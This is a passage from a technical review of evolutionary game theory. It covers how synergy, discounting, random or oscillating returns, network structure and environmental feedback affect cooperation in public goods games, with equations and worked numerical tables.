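Suppose that half of all groups of five have $w = 1+\delta$ and half have $w = 1-\delta$. The odd powers of $\delta$ cancel, and the power in the formula becomes

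$$\tfrac12(1+\delta x)^4+\tfrac12(1-\delta x)^4 = 1+6\delta^2x^2+\delta^4x^4 .$$

The average synergy factor is 1, as in the linear game, but the multiplier exceeds 1 at every $x$ above zero because synergy can increase the value of later contributions without limit, while discounting can reduce it only to zero. With $\delta = 0.5$, the fifth contribution is worth 0.06 times the first in a discounting group and 5.06 times the first in a synergistic one, or 2.56 times on average.

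A mixture of this kind can make cooperation stable where a constant return would not. With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, the linear game ends in full defection. An even mix with $\delta = 0.5$ makes the game bistable, and cooperation takes over if more than 41% of the population cooperates at the start. Full cooperation becomes stable once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.20. Variation doesn't help cooperators when they are rare, because the multiplier is 1 at $x = 0$.

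The conclusion also depends on what the comparison holds constant. An even mix of $w = 1.15$ and $w = 0.71$ leaves the average value of a fifth contribution unchanged, but the third is worth on average only 0.91 times the first. In this comparison, variation makes cooperation less rewarding in a mixed population. So the rule applies to variation around a fixed average $w$, and a biologist who has measured only the average output of full groups couldn't use it directly.

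### Groups that are synergistic or discounting at random

Wenqiang Zhu and colleagues study unequal mixtures in *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*. Each game has $w = 1+\delta$ with probability $q$ and $w = 1-\delta$ otherwise. Players don't know in advance which kind of game they will face. The average gain in a very large, well-mixed population is

$$\frac{g(x)}{c} = \frac{r}{N}\left[q(1+\delta x)^{N-1}+(1-q)(1-\delta x)^{N-1}\right]-1 .$$

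Only average payoffs enter this equation, so uncertainty itself has no effect. A population with a fixed proportion of synergistic groups would behave the same way.

At $x = 0$ the gain is positive if $r > N$. At $x = 1$ it is positive if $rV > N$, where

$$V = q(1+\delta)^{N-1}+(1-q)(1-\delta)^{N-1}$$

is the average value of the last contribution relative to the first. The model has five possible outcomes. The examples use Zhu and colleagues' parameters for groups of five.

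| Condition | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $r < N$ and $rV < N$ | Defection takes over | r = 3, q = 0.6, δ = 0.2 |
| $r < N$ and $rV > N$ | Full defection and full cooperation are both stable | r = 3, q = 0.6, δ = 0.4; barrier at 67% |
| $r > N$ and $rV < N$ | Coexistence | r = 5.1, q = 0.4, δ = 0.1; 32% cooperators |
| $r > N$, $rV > N$ and the gain stays positive in between | Cooperation takes over | r = 5.1, q = 0.6, δ = 0.1 |
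| $r > N$, $rV > N$ and the gain becomes negative in between | A mixture and full cooperation are both stable | r = 5.1, q = 0.4, δ = 0.15 |

Coexistence and the last outcome both require $q < 1/2$. The gain can fall and then rise only if $\delta$ also exceeds

$$\delta^* = \frac{1-s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/(N-2)},$$

in which case it is lowest at $x = \delta^*/\delta$.

In the last example, $r/N = 1.02$ and $\delta^* = 0.067$. The gains from switching to cooperation when zero, one, two, three or four co-players cooperate are +0.020, −0.011, −0.018, −0.004 and +0.033, respectively. Discounting groups are more common, so a second or third contribution is worth less than the first on average. By the fifth contribution, the large returns in synergistic groups outweigh the losses in the other groups.

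The average gain is lowest at $x = 0.45$, where it is −0.007. Solving $g(x) = 0$ gives a stable mixture with 22% cooperators and an unstable equilibrium at 69%. A population that starts with few cooperators settles at the mixture and earns an average of 0.87 per player. If it starts with more than 69% cooperators, it reaches full cooperation and earns 4.02 per player. A model that replaced $w$ with its average of 0.97 would predict only a mixture, with 16% cooperators, and not full cooperation.

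With these values of $q$ and $\delta$, the two outcomes are both stable only when $r$ is between 5 and 5.14, and contributing never changes a player's average payoff by more than about 3% of the cost. Even so, Zhu and colleagues found both outcomes in simulations with 10,000 players.

Stronger nonlinearity can make full cooperation stable at a lower $r$, even when synergistic games are in the minority. With $q = 0.3$ in groups of five, full cooperation is stable above $r = 5.5$ if $\delta = 0.2$, above 4.0 if $\delta = 0.4$ and above 2.5 if $\delta = 0.6$. Zhu and colleagues also let synergistic and discounted games depart from linearity by different amounts. The strength of synergy mostly determined the outcome, and the strength of discounting mattered only when synergy was rare.

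The same asymmetry explains why the effect of group size reverses as groups grow. With $r = 5$, $q = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.4$, cooperation takes over in groups of up to four. In groups of six, it spreads only if more than 73% of players cooperate at the start. This threshold falls to 58% in groups of ten and 19% in groups of 50. Compared with a linear return, the mixture lowers the expected value of the pool when there are two to five contributors but raises it when there are six or more. If every group had the average factor of 0.84 instead, defection would take over in all groups of five or more. As with constant synergy, the recovery of cooperation in very large groups depends on returns that never level off.

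### When a network hinders cooperation

Zhu and colleagues then place the players on a network where each player has the same number of neighbours and hosts a game with them. Players copy neighbours by pairwise comparison under weak selection. As explained earlier, the network does not affect linear games under this rule, so any effect it has must come from the nonlinear returns.

The table gives thresholds for $r$ with four neighbours, groups of five and $\delta = 0.6$. The network values follow from Zhu and colleagues' pair approximation.

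| Probability of synergy q | Full cooperation is stable above: well-mixed | On a network | Rare cooperators can invade above: well-mixed | On a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.76 | 4.53 | 5 | 5.73 |
| 0.3 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 5 | 5.23 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.59 | 5 | 4.14 |

The network raises both thresholds when synergy is rare. When synergy is common, the network makes full cooperation harder to sustain at low returns but lets rare cooperators invade sooner. Zhu and colleagues say that cooperation emerges more easily in well-mixed populations and stabilises more easily on networks. They use "emerges" to mean that a population can sustain cooperation from some starting point, and "stabilises" to mean that defectors disappear.

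Clustering explains the pattern. In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator makes the only contribution in its group. On a network, it often has a cooperating neighbour, so its contribution may be the second or third. Second and third contributions are worth less on average than the first if most games involve discounting, and more if synergy is common enough. Similarly, a rare defector on a network often has defecting neighbours, so the stability of full cooperation no longer depends only on the valuable last contribution.

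In simulations with $r = 4$ and $\delta = 0.6$, the well-mixed population did better at $q = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, and the network did better at higher values of $q$. The advantage at $q = 0.2$ is small, since even the well-mixed population must start with about 95% cooperators. These results also depend on the imitation rule. Under death-birth updating, a network already helps cooperation in the linear game, which could offset the harm from discounting.

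Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, find that payoffs can be averaged in two-player games on networks. In their model, neighbours switch between games at random times, independently of what they do. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, payoffs affect the conditions for cooperation only through their averages, weighted by the time spent in each game. This agrees with the results above, in which averaging payoffs is correct but averaging $w$ is not.

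### An oscillating return with punishment

*Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (Alfaro and Sanjuán, 2022) varies the multiplication factor as a sine wave around an average $r_0$. Its 90,000 players occupy a square lattice, play in groups of five and imitate neighbours by pairwise comparison. Besides cooperators and defectors, the model has punishers, who contribute 1 and pay a further 0.0125 per game to support fines. In the main version, a defector pays a fine of 0.125 in each game that includes at least one punisher.

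With a constant factor of 3.6, punishers and defectors were about equally common. A slow oscillation of moderate amplitude made each dominate in turn, with punishers ahead on average. When the amplitude was large enough, defectors took over after one cycle. Rapid oscillations had almost no effect. Punishers could survive larger amplitudes when $r_0$ was higher and, up to a limit, when the oscillation was faster. Alfaro and Sanjuán conclude that instability in the return hinders cooperation.

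Amplitude matters here, unlike in the benchmark, because punishers survive at an average factor of 3.6 by forming clusters on the lattice. In a very large, well-mixed population, they would die out at that average with or without an oscillation. Becoming a punisher saves a defector at most the fine of 0.125, so switching can raise its payoff only if $r$ is above 4.44. On the lattice, a low return breaks up the clusters, which changes the payoffs that players receive when the return recovers. The rate at which the log-odds change therefore no longer depends on $r$ alone, so the averaging argument fails.

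The lattice is also finite, and players can only copy strategies that still exist. If the last punisher disappears during a poor phase, punishers can't return in the next good phase. This would explain why slow oscillations do harm at smaller amplitudes than faster ones, since they give defectors more time to eliminate punishers. Occasional mutation might let punishers return. The starting phase also matters, as punishers dominated at the very lowest frequencies because every simulation began with a rising return.

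The imitation rule also departs from the benchmark, because the probability of copying a neighbour levels off when payoff differences are large. Suppose $r$ is 4 for three quarters of the time and 10 for the rest, averaging 5.5. With Alfaro and Sanjuán's imitation rule and five games per player, cooperation would decline in a well-mixed population without punishers, because the brief periods of very high returns hardly speed up imitation. But if $r$ follows a sine wave, it spends equal time above and below its average, so this effect alone could not reverse the direction of selection in a well-mixed population.

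In further simulations, punishers paid their costs at once but defectors paid the fine five steps later, with each player having on average one chance per step to change strategy. Punishers almost disappeared and defectors became more common, although ordinary cooperators survived at somewhat lower returns than before. A late fine leaves a defector's payoff intact at first, so neighbours can copy the defector before the punishment takes effect. Alfaro and Sanjuán also combined the delay with an oscillating return, but found no special effect when its period matched the delay.

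### Fast and slow change

The speed of change matters even without a lattice if the gain from switching depends on the share of cooperators. For example, suppose groups have five members, with $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, and $w$ alternates between 1.5 and 0.5 in all groups at once. If $w$ alternates very quickly, the population responds to the average gain, as in the even mixture of groups, and cooperation takes over whenever the initial share of cooperators is above 41%.

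When returns alternate slowly, the population responds to each phase separately. Cooperation spreads in a synergistic phase if more than 11% of the population cooperates, and it always declines in a discounting phase. A population that starts with 50% cooperators therefore reaches full cooperation if a long synergistic phase comes first. If a discounting phase comes first and lasts more than about four units of time, the share of cooperators falls below 11% and cooperation never recovers. Full defection and full cooperation are stable at either speed of alternation, but the speed affects which of them the population reaches.

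For two-player games, Allahverdyan and colleagues calculate how much the outcome changes when payoffs oscillate rapidly but not infinitely fast. Because the population partly tracks the changing payoffs, extra terms appear in the equation for its average composition. These terms can create a stable mixture that average payoffs alone would not predict. They shrink to zero as the oscillation becomes faster, and they vanish if all payoffs rise and fall together. They don't change the stability of full cooperation or full defection, so they can't help a rare cooperator invade.

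Whether fast or slow change is better for cooperation depends on how quickly the population responds to each game. Szolnoki and Perc (2019), in *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, simulated alternating pairs of two-player games on a lattice. When by-product mutualism alternated with a snowdrift game, slow changes led to more cooperation, because the snowdrift game's checkerboard pattern of cooperators and defectors formed almost at once, while the large clusters of cooperators favoured by by-product mutualism needed time to grow. When by-product mutualism alternated with a stag hunt, fast changes were better, because defectors gained more ground during long phases than cooperators could win back. Cooperation stayed close to the average of the two games' separate levels at almost any speed only when both were snowdrift games.

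In the three-player game modelled by Baron and Galla (2016) in *Sojourn times and fixation dynamics in multi-player games with fluctuating environments*, mutants that took over the population did so fastest when the environment switched at an intermediate speed. The population has 50 members, and the environment switches at random between two states. Both states have equilibria at 30% and 70% mutants, but only the lower one is stable in the first state and only the upper one in the second. A mutant's descendants can therefore rise to 30% in the first state, to 70% after a switch, and to the whole population after a switch back. Very slow switching delays this because the population stays near each stable equilibrium until the next switch, and very fast switching delays it because the opposing effects of the two states largely cancel.

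## A multiplication factor that responds to behaviour

Players can also change the value of a contribution themselves. Fishing crews deplete the stock they live on, and bacteria that release an enzyme alter the supply of food around them. A model of this environmental feedback needs one equation for the share of cooperators $x$ and another for a variable $n$ that describes the environment:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,g(x,n), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = \varepsilon\,h(x,n).$$

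Here $g$ is the average gain from switching to cooperation, which now depends on the environment as well as on the other players. The function $h$ describes how the environment changes, and $\varepsilon$ sets how fast the environment does so relative to the spread of strategies.

### Reinforcing and relaxing feedback

Feedback can raise the return as cooperation spreads, which reinforces any change in behaviour, or lower it, which works against the change. The linear game shows the difference. In the earlier example with groups of five and $c = 1$, the multiplication factor alternated between 3 and 8 for outside reasons. Suppose that it instead moves between these limits in response to the share of cooperators:

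$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left(\frac{r}{5}-1\right), \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \pm\,0.2\,(r-3)(8-r)\left(x-\tfrac12\right).$$

With the plus sign, the feedback is reinforcing. The return rises when more than half the population cooperates and falls otherwise, so the population ends in either full cooperation with $r$ at 8 or full defection with $r$ at 3. The outcome depends on both the starting return and the starting share of cooperators. A population with 20% cooperators reaches full cooperation if $r$ starts above about 6.6, because cooperators then pass 50% before the return falls too far.

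With the minus sign, the feedback is relaxing and the population cycles. If it starts with 20% cooperators and $r = 5$, $r$ climbs to 6.6 while cooperators recover, then drops to 3.7 after they become the majority. Their share swings between 20% and 80% indefinitely. Cooperators always recover when they are rare, which isn't guaranteed under reinforcing feedback, but full cooperation never lasts.

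As with outside changes, neither kind of feedback can sustain cooperation if everyone in a well-mixed population has the same factor and it always stays clearly below $N$.

The loops in this example neither grow nor shrink, because the gain from switching in the linear game doesn't depend on $x$. In general, when relaxing feedback makes a population circle a mixed equilibrium, small swings around it die down if

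$$x(1-x)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x} + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial n} < 0$$

at that equilibrium. The first term is positive if cooperation becomes more rewarding as it spreads, which amplifies the swings. The second is negative if the environment limits itself, as when a resource grows more slowly the more of it there is. Both terms are zero in the example.

### When the speed of feedback matters

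In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) studied relaxing feedback in a two-player game. Their variable $n$ runs from 0 for a depleted environment, where cooperating pays, to 1 for a replete one, where defecting pays. Payoffs in between are weighted averages of those at the two extremes. A cooperator improves the environment at $\theta$ times the rate at which a defector degrades it, so the environment improves when $x$ exceeds $1/(1+\theta)$. If the payoffs at the two extremes mirror each other, the population cycles forever. If the gain from cooperating instead rises with $x$ at the equilibrium, the swings grow, and the population spends ever longer near full cooperation or full defection, with the environment nearly replete or depleted. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the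 commons. If the gain falls with $x$, the swings die down and both types persist in an environment of intermediate quality. The speed $\varepsilon$ doesn't affect which of these happens, because the environment has no self-limiting effect and so the second term above is zero.

The imitation rule can also change the outcome. According to *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022), nonlinear imitation can produce a limit cycle, a repeating path that the population approaches from other starting points.

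Many environments also change on their own. A fish stock regrows, for instance, and a built structure decays without upkeep. Wang and Fu (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, review a broader model from *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* that adds such intrinsic dynamics:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \varepsilon_1 f(n) + \varepsilon_2 h(x,n).$$

The first term describes how the environment changes by itself, and the second describes the players' effect on it. Weitz and colleagues' model is the special case in which the environment does not change by itself and there is a single tipping point, the share of cooperators at which the environment switches from degrading to improving.

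Intrinsic growth or decay makes speed important. In the simplest version for a decaying resource, $dn/dt = \varepsilon a(x-n)$, where $a$ is the decay rate, the environment moves towards a level set by the current share of cooperators. One of Weitz and colleagues' examples has the gain

$$g = 0.25 + 1.25x - n(0.5 + 1.5x).$$

If the environment has a tipping point, the swings in cooperation grow however fast the environment responds. With a decaying resource, the same payoffs give an equilibrium at 73% cooperators, which is stable if $\varepsilon a$ is above 0.031. Below that, the environment lags too far behind the players' behaviour, and the population overshoots the equilibrium.

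Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, consider the opposite extreme, in which the environment responds immediately and $n$ always equals $x$. This leaves only one equation, so the population can't cycle. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma in a replete environment and the payoffs reverse in a depleted one, any mixed population settles at exactly 50% cooperators.

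Cooperation doesn't always restore the environment, however. In Wang and Fu's model of a shared resource, harsh punishment makes people cooperate, but a depleted resource with very limited capacity for growth still doesn't recover.

### Separate factors for cooperators and defectors

*Evolutionary dynamics of group cooperation with asymmetrical environmental feedback* (Shao, Wang and Fu, 2019) applies relaxing feedback to the linear public goods game but keeps every multiplication factor below $N$. A factor shared by everyone couldn't sustain cooperation under these conditions, so the result depends on treating cooperators and defectors differently. The model is meant for projects such as crowdsourcing, where an organiser can offer contributors better terms.

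Each player hosts a game with $N-1$ randomly chosen others. The factor is $r_C$ if the host cooperates and $r_D$ if the host defects. With $c = 1$, the average payoffs are

$$P_C = \frac{r_C}{N}\bigl[1+(N-1)x\bigr] - 1, \qquad P_D = \frac{r_D}{N}(N-1)x .$$

In the main version of the model, $r_D$ is constant and $r_C$ changes according to

$$\frac{dr_C}{dt} = \varepsilon\,(r_C-r_{\min})(r_{\max}-r_C)\bigl[\theta(1-x)P_D - xP_C\bigr],$$

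where $1 < r_{\min} < r_{\max} < N$. The terms $xP_C$ and $(1-x)P_D$ are the total payoffs of cooperators and defectors, per member of the population. The factor for cooperators falls when their total exceeds $\theta$ times that of defectors, as it might if the organiser had a limited budget.

At a mixed equilibrium, the two types earn the same on average, so the bracket is zero only if $x = \theta(1-x)$. The equilibrium is therefore

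$$x^* = \frac{\theta}{1+\theta}, \qquad r_C^* = \frac{N+(N-1)x^*r_D}{1+(N-1)x^*},$$

provided that $r_C^*$ lies within its limits. The share of cooperators depends only on $\theta$. A higher $\theta$ leads to more cooperators, each with a lower factor.

This equilibrium is stable only if the feedback is faster than

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{(N-1)(1-x^*)(r_C^*-r_D)}{\bigl[1+(N-1)x^*\bigr](r_C^*-r_{\min})(r_{\max}-r_C^*)}.$$

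The numerator comes from an effect that amplifies swings. Another cooperating co-player adds $r_C/N$ to a cooperator's payoff but only $r_D/N$ to a defector's, so cooperation becomes more attractive as it spreads. The denominator comes from the way $r_C$ limits itself. A higher $r_C$ increases cooperators' total payoff, which then lowers $r_C$. Fast feedback makes this correction strong enough to damp the swings.

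Shao and colleagues illustrate the model with groups of four, $\theta = 2$ and a factor for cooperators between 1.5 and 3.5. Two thirds of the population cooperates at the mixed equilibrium.

| Factor for defectors | Factor for cooperators at the mixture | Speed needed for a stable mixture | Is full cooperation also stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.27 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 2.33 | 0.29 | No |

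(The paper gives the second threshold as 2/9, or 0.22, but its formula gives 2/7.)

In the first case with $\varepsilon = 1.5$, populations that start close to the mixture approach it through damped oscillations, while those that start further away end in full defection or full cooperation. At $\varepsilon = 1$, every population that starts away from the mixture eventually loses one of the two types.

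Full defection is stable at any feedback speed. A rare cooperator earns $r_C/N - 1$, which is negative because $r_C$ stays below $N$. The feedback can therefore preserve cooperation that is already common, but it can't help the first few cooperators spread.

In an appendix, Shao and colleagues let both factors evolve, with $r_D$ rising whenever $r_C$ falls. Two thirds of players still cooperate at a mixed equilibrium with $\theta = 2$, but these equilibria now form a line, each with a different pair of factors. This happens because both factors stop changing under the same condition, which leaves only two conditions for three variables. The starting point determines which pair the population reaches. With $r_D$ limited to between 0.5 and 1.5 and both feedback speeds at 0.5, most of the line is stable. At speeds of 0.1, none of it is stable, and cooperation disappears unless the population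 starts exactly at an equilibrium.

An organiser could also use such lines of equilibria to guide a population. In *Steering eco-evolutionary game dynamics with manifold control*, which Wang and Fu summarise, $r_C$ changes at a rate proportional to the payoff difference $P_C - P_D$, among other factors, so every combination of $x$ and $r_C$ that makes the two payoffs equal is an equilibrium. These equilibria form a curve, parts of which are stable if the organiser lowers $r_C$ fast enough when cooperators earn more than defectors and raises it when they earn less.

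In one example, a population starts with 20% cooperators and $r_C = 1.6$. The organiser first uses a feedback rule that brings the population to a stable part of the curve, then switches to a rule that makes this part unstable. A small push then sends the population to full cooperation. The method requires someone who can observe the population and change the rules, so it describes a managed project better than a natural environment.

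### Rewarding groups that cooperate more than average

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive and Bounded Investment Returns Promote Cooperation in Spatial Public Goods Games*, give each group of five on a square lattice its own multiplication factor. After each round, the factor of group $i$ changes to

$$r_i(t+1) = r_i(t) + a\,(x_i - x),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of cooperators in the group, $x$ is the share in the whole population and $a$ is the strength of the feedback. The factor stops at a lower or upper limit if the rule would take it further. Players copy neighbours by pairwise comparison.

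This feedback reinforces differences between groups. When half the population cooperates, the factor rises by $0.3a$ per round in a group with four cooperators and falls by $0.3a$ in a group with one. Without limits on the factor, these changes cancel across the lattice, so the average factor stays at its starting value and the feedback only moves returns from groups with few cooperators to groups with many.

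The table shows the long-run share of cooperators when feedback is strong. The factors start at 1 in the first four rows and at the upper limit in the last two.

| Limits on the factor | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | None |
| −5 to 5 | About 80% |
| −10 to 10 | 100% |
| No limits | High, but some defectors survive |
| 1 to 4.2 | About 80% |
| 1 to 4.8 | 100% |

If the factor's upper limit is too low, cooperators can't survive even in the best groups. But removing the limits also prevents full cooperation, because the rule compares each group with the population average. Once 90% of players cooperate, a group with four cooperators out of five is below average, and its factor falls by $0.1a$ per round. Without a lower limit, the factors in groups with the last defectors can become so negative that cooperators in those groups never gain an advantage.

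The strength of the feedback matters for a similar reason. With limits of −10 and 10 and $a = 5$, a group with four cooperators in a population where half cooperate needs 14 rounds to rise from the lower limit to the upper. Meanwhile, cooperators at the edges of clusters earn little more than the defectors beside them, and the two types coexist for a very long time. With much stronger feedback, a group can reach the upper limit in a single round, and cooperators take over.

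A negative factor means that contributions destroy value, which is rare in real public goods. The last two rows are therefore more convincing. With a fixed factor, cooperators in this model survive only if it is above 4.1 and take over only if it is above 5.4. With strong feedback, they take over even though no group's factor exceeds 4.8. The average return is no higher than with a fixed factor of 4.8, so the improvement comes from how the feedback distributes returns among groups.

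Chen and colleagues report that the rule also helps cooperation in well-mixed populations and on other networks. But the rule requires information about the whole population, which isn't available in a pasture or a bacterial colony. A local environment more plausibly responds to its own users, as in their example of herders whose overgrazing gradually turns grassland into desert.

### Feedback through population density

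Cooperation can also change the return by changing the size of the population. *Ecological feedback on diffusion dynamics* describes the ecological public goods game, in which payoffs affect how fast the population grows and individuals in a sparse population form smaller groups. Smaller groups favour cooperators, because contributing raises an individual's own payoff only if the group has fewer than $r$ members.

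Suppose that $r = 3$, groups have up to eight members and each possible co-player is present with a probability equal to the population density. Players who find no partners don't play. Averaged over group sizes, cooperators do better than defectors when density is below 31% of its maximum and worse when it is higher. Cooperators make the population grow, which enlarges groups and gives defectors the advantage. Defectors then make the population shrink, which restores the advantage to cooperators if the population doesn't die out first. The multiplication factor stays constant, but the return to each contributor changes with group size. *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006) concludes that this feedback can maintain cooperation.

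Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019), in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, combine population growth with an S-shaped benefit. Their model describes cells that share a secreted substance with a neighbourhood of $N$ cells. If a share $p$ of the neighbourhood produces the substance, the growth rate per day in one of their examples is

$$\frac{1+e^2}{1+e^{2-5p}},$$

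minus a cost of 0.5 for producers. A producer counts itself in $p$, which gives it an advantage in small neighbourhoods. Crowding multiplies both types' growth rates by $1 - Y/K$, where $Y$ is the number of cells and $K$ is the maximum.

If both types die at the same rate, crowding affects the speed of selection but not its direction. The outcome then depends on the neighbourhood size, which the basic model holds fixed. The table follows from their equations, which apply the benefit curve to the average neighbourhood.

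| Neighbourhood size | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Cooperation takes over |
| 6 to 10 | Coexistence, with 98% cooperators at N = 6 and 80% at N = 10 |
| 11 to 20 | Full defection and a mixture are both stable; at N = 15, the barrier is at 14% and the mixture at 65% |
| 21 or more | Defection takes over |

As in earlier models with two stable states, the outcome depends on the direction of change, an effect called hysteresis. If the neighbourhood slowly expands, for example because the substance diffuses further, the share of cooperators falls to 49% at $N = 20$ and then collapses. Cooperators can't return until the neighbourhood shrinks to ten cells.

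In a second version, Kimmel and colleagues repeatedly distribute the cells at random among a fixed number of compartments. The average neighbourhood then grows with the population, so population size now affects the game itself. They again found hysteresis when they changed the number of compartments without restarting the population, and coexistence at intermediate numbers of compartments.

This feedback matters more when cooperation has a larger effect on population size. With $K = 1{,}000$ and the simulations' death rate of 0.1 per day, a population of defectors has 900 cells and one of cooperators has 987, so neighbourhood sizes differ by only about 10%. At a death rate of 0.5, the populations would have 500 and 933 cells. With 50 compartments, a population of defectors would then have neighbourhoods of ten cells, small enough for cooperators to invade. As cooperators spread, the average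 neighbourhood would grow to about 18 cells and the population would settle at 56% cooperators. If neighbourhoods always had 18 cells, cooperators could reach that mixture only by starting above 23%. Density feedback removes this barrier here because neighbourhoods are small when cooperators are rare.

Kimmel and colleagues caution that this feedback may be weak in tissues and microbial colonies. If a secreted nutrient supplies a fixed number of nearby cells no matter how densely they are packed, population growth doesn't enlarge the group that shares it.

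## Feedback in games with synergy and discounting

In most of the feedback models above, the players' behaviour changes a multiplication factor or the size of their groups. Their behaviour can also change whether further contributions are worth more or less than the first. For example, a team might work together more efficiently after it has earned trust, while a shared facility might become congested once most people support it.

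### When cooperation leads to discounting

A 2025 model by Jiang and colleagues starts from *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, in which each group has $w = 1+\delta$ with a fixed probability $q$ and $w = 1-\delta$ otherwise. They let $q$ fall when cooperators are common and rise when they are rare. Their rationale is that a central authority makes synergy more likely to encourage cooperation, but has limited resources to spend once cooperation has spread. With $c = 1$, the average gain from switching to cooperation is still

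$$g(x,q) = \frac{r}{N}\left[q(1+\delta x)^{N-1}+(1-q)(1-\delta x)^{N-1}\right]-1,$$

and the two equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,g(x,q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \varepsilon\,q(1-q)\bigl[(1-x)-\theta x\bigr].$$

The parameter $\theta$ measures how strongly the environment responds to cooperators relative to defectors. (The paper uses $p = 1-q$, the probability of discounting.)

At an equilibrium with both types of player and both types of game, the bracket in the second equation must be zero, so $x^* = 1/(1+\theta)$. Setting $g$ to zero then gives the share of synergistic groups:

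$$q^* = \frac{N/r-(1-\delta x^*)^{N-1}}{(1+\delta x^*)^{N-1}-(1-\delta x^*)^{N-1}}.$$

For groups of five with $\theta = 2$ and $\delta = 0.4$, a third of the population cooperates at this equilibrium. At $r = 4$, contributors break even only if 63% of groups are synergistic, compared with 14% at $r = 7$.

To find out whether the equilibrium is stable, consider how a small disturbance changes each variable's rate of change. These effects form the Jacobian matrix, which at the equilibrium is

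$$J = \begin{pmatrix} x^*(1-x^*)\,\dfrac{\partial g}{\partial x} & x^*(1-x^*)\,\dfrac{\partial g}{\partial q} \\[2mm] -\varepsilon(1+\theta)\,q^*(1-q^*) & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The equilibrium is stable if the determinant is positive and the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is negative. The determinant is always positive, because more synergy makes cooperation more rewarding while more cooperation reduces synergy. The lower diagonal entry is zero, so the trace has the sign of $\partial g/\partial x$. The equilibrium is therefore stable exactly when the gain from switching to cooperation falls as cooperation spreads.

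In the example, $\partial g/\partial x$ is +0.87 at $r = 4$ and −0.81 at $r = 7$. At the lower return, most groups must be synergistic for contributors to break even, so each additional cooperator makes contributing more attractive and the population moves away from the equilibrium. At the higher return, most groups have discounting, and additional cooperators make contributing less attractive.

The slope changes sign where $q(1+\delta x^*)^{N-2} = (1-q)(1-\delta x^*)^{N-2}$. Combining this with $g = 0$ gives the return above which the equilibrium is stable:

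$$r^* = \frac{N}{2}\left[\frac{1}{(1-\delta x^*)^{N-2}}+\frac{1}{(1+\delta x^*)^{N-2}}\right].$$

The table gives all the long-run outcomes for the example.

| Multiplication factor r | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Full defection; all groups would be synergistic |
| 5 to 5.56 | Lasting cycles in cooperation and synergy |
| 5.56 to 8.86 | 33% cooperators; a mix of synergistic and discounting groups |
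| 8.86 to 38.6 | More than 33% cooperators; all groups have discounting |
| Above 38.6 | Full cooperation; all groups have discounting |

This feedback can destabilize full cooperation that would be stable in a fixed environment. If half of all groups were always synergistic, full cooperation would be stable at $r = 4$, and the population would reach it from any starting share of cooperators above 51%. With feedback, widespread cooperation eventually makes every group discounting, and full cooperation is then stable only at very high returns. The feedback also can't help cooperation get started when $r$ is below $N$, because a lone cooperator doesn't benefit from synergy, even if every group is synergistic.

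### Lasting cycles

Between $r = N$ and $r^*$, none of the equilibria is stable. Jiang and colleagues use the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a standard result about systems with two variables, to show that the population must then approach a limit cycle. Cooperators spread while synergy is common, but as they spread, discounting takes over and they decline until synergy returns.

In the oscillating tragedy of the commons that Weitz and colleagues described, the swings instead keep growing. They can't do so in this range, because cooperators and defectors coexist even when every group has discounting. Near that state of coexistence, the share of cooperators is low enough for synergy to return, which draws the population back into the cycle.

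Jiang and colleagues state in their introduction that a mismatch between the feedback's sensitivity and the speed of evolution is sufficient to cause limit cycles. Their stability condition supports the claim about sensitivity but not speed, because the feedback speed $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in the trace and so can't turn a stable mixture into a cycle.

Their simulations agree with the condition. They ran the equations for groups of five with $r = 8$ and $\delta = 0.5$, using three values of $\theta$ and feedback speeds of 0.3, 1 and 5. For each $\theta$, the type of outcome was the same at every speed.

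| Sensitivity θ | Outcome at all three speeds | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Limit cycle | 67% |
| 1 | Stable mixture with both types of group | 50% |
| 5 | Stable mixture with only discounting groups | 22% |

Faster feedback made the environment swing more widely during limit cycles but hardly changed the range of cooperation. It also made temporary swings more pronounced as the population approached a stable mixture. The second effect follows from the Jacobian. In the earlier example with $r = 7$, swings around the equilibrium lose half their size about every eight units of time at any $\varepsilon$ above 0.07. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one full swing would take 99 units, so it fades before it can be seen. At $\varepsilon = 5$, a full swing takes eight units, so several are visible.

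The averages in the table follow from the equation for $q$. Dividing it by $q(1-q)$ gives the rate of change of the log-odds of synergy, $\varepsilon[1-(1+\theta)x]$. The log-odds return to the same value after each cycle, so $x$ must average $1/(1+\theta)$ over a cycle, which is its value at the unstable equilibrium.

The paper advises policymakers to adjust the sensitivity of feedback to avoid large fluctuations, for instance in charitable donations, but doing so can reduce average cooperation. With these values of $r$ and $\delta$, raising $\theta$ lowers the average share of cooperators, and the cycles stop only once $\theta$ exceeds 0.76. No stable mixture has more than 57% cooperators, whereas the cycle at $\theta = 0.5$ averages 67%.

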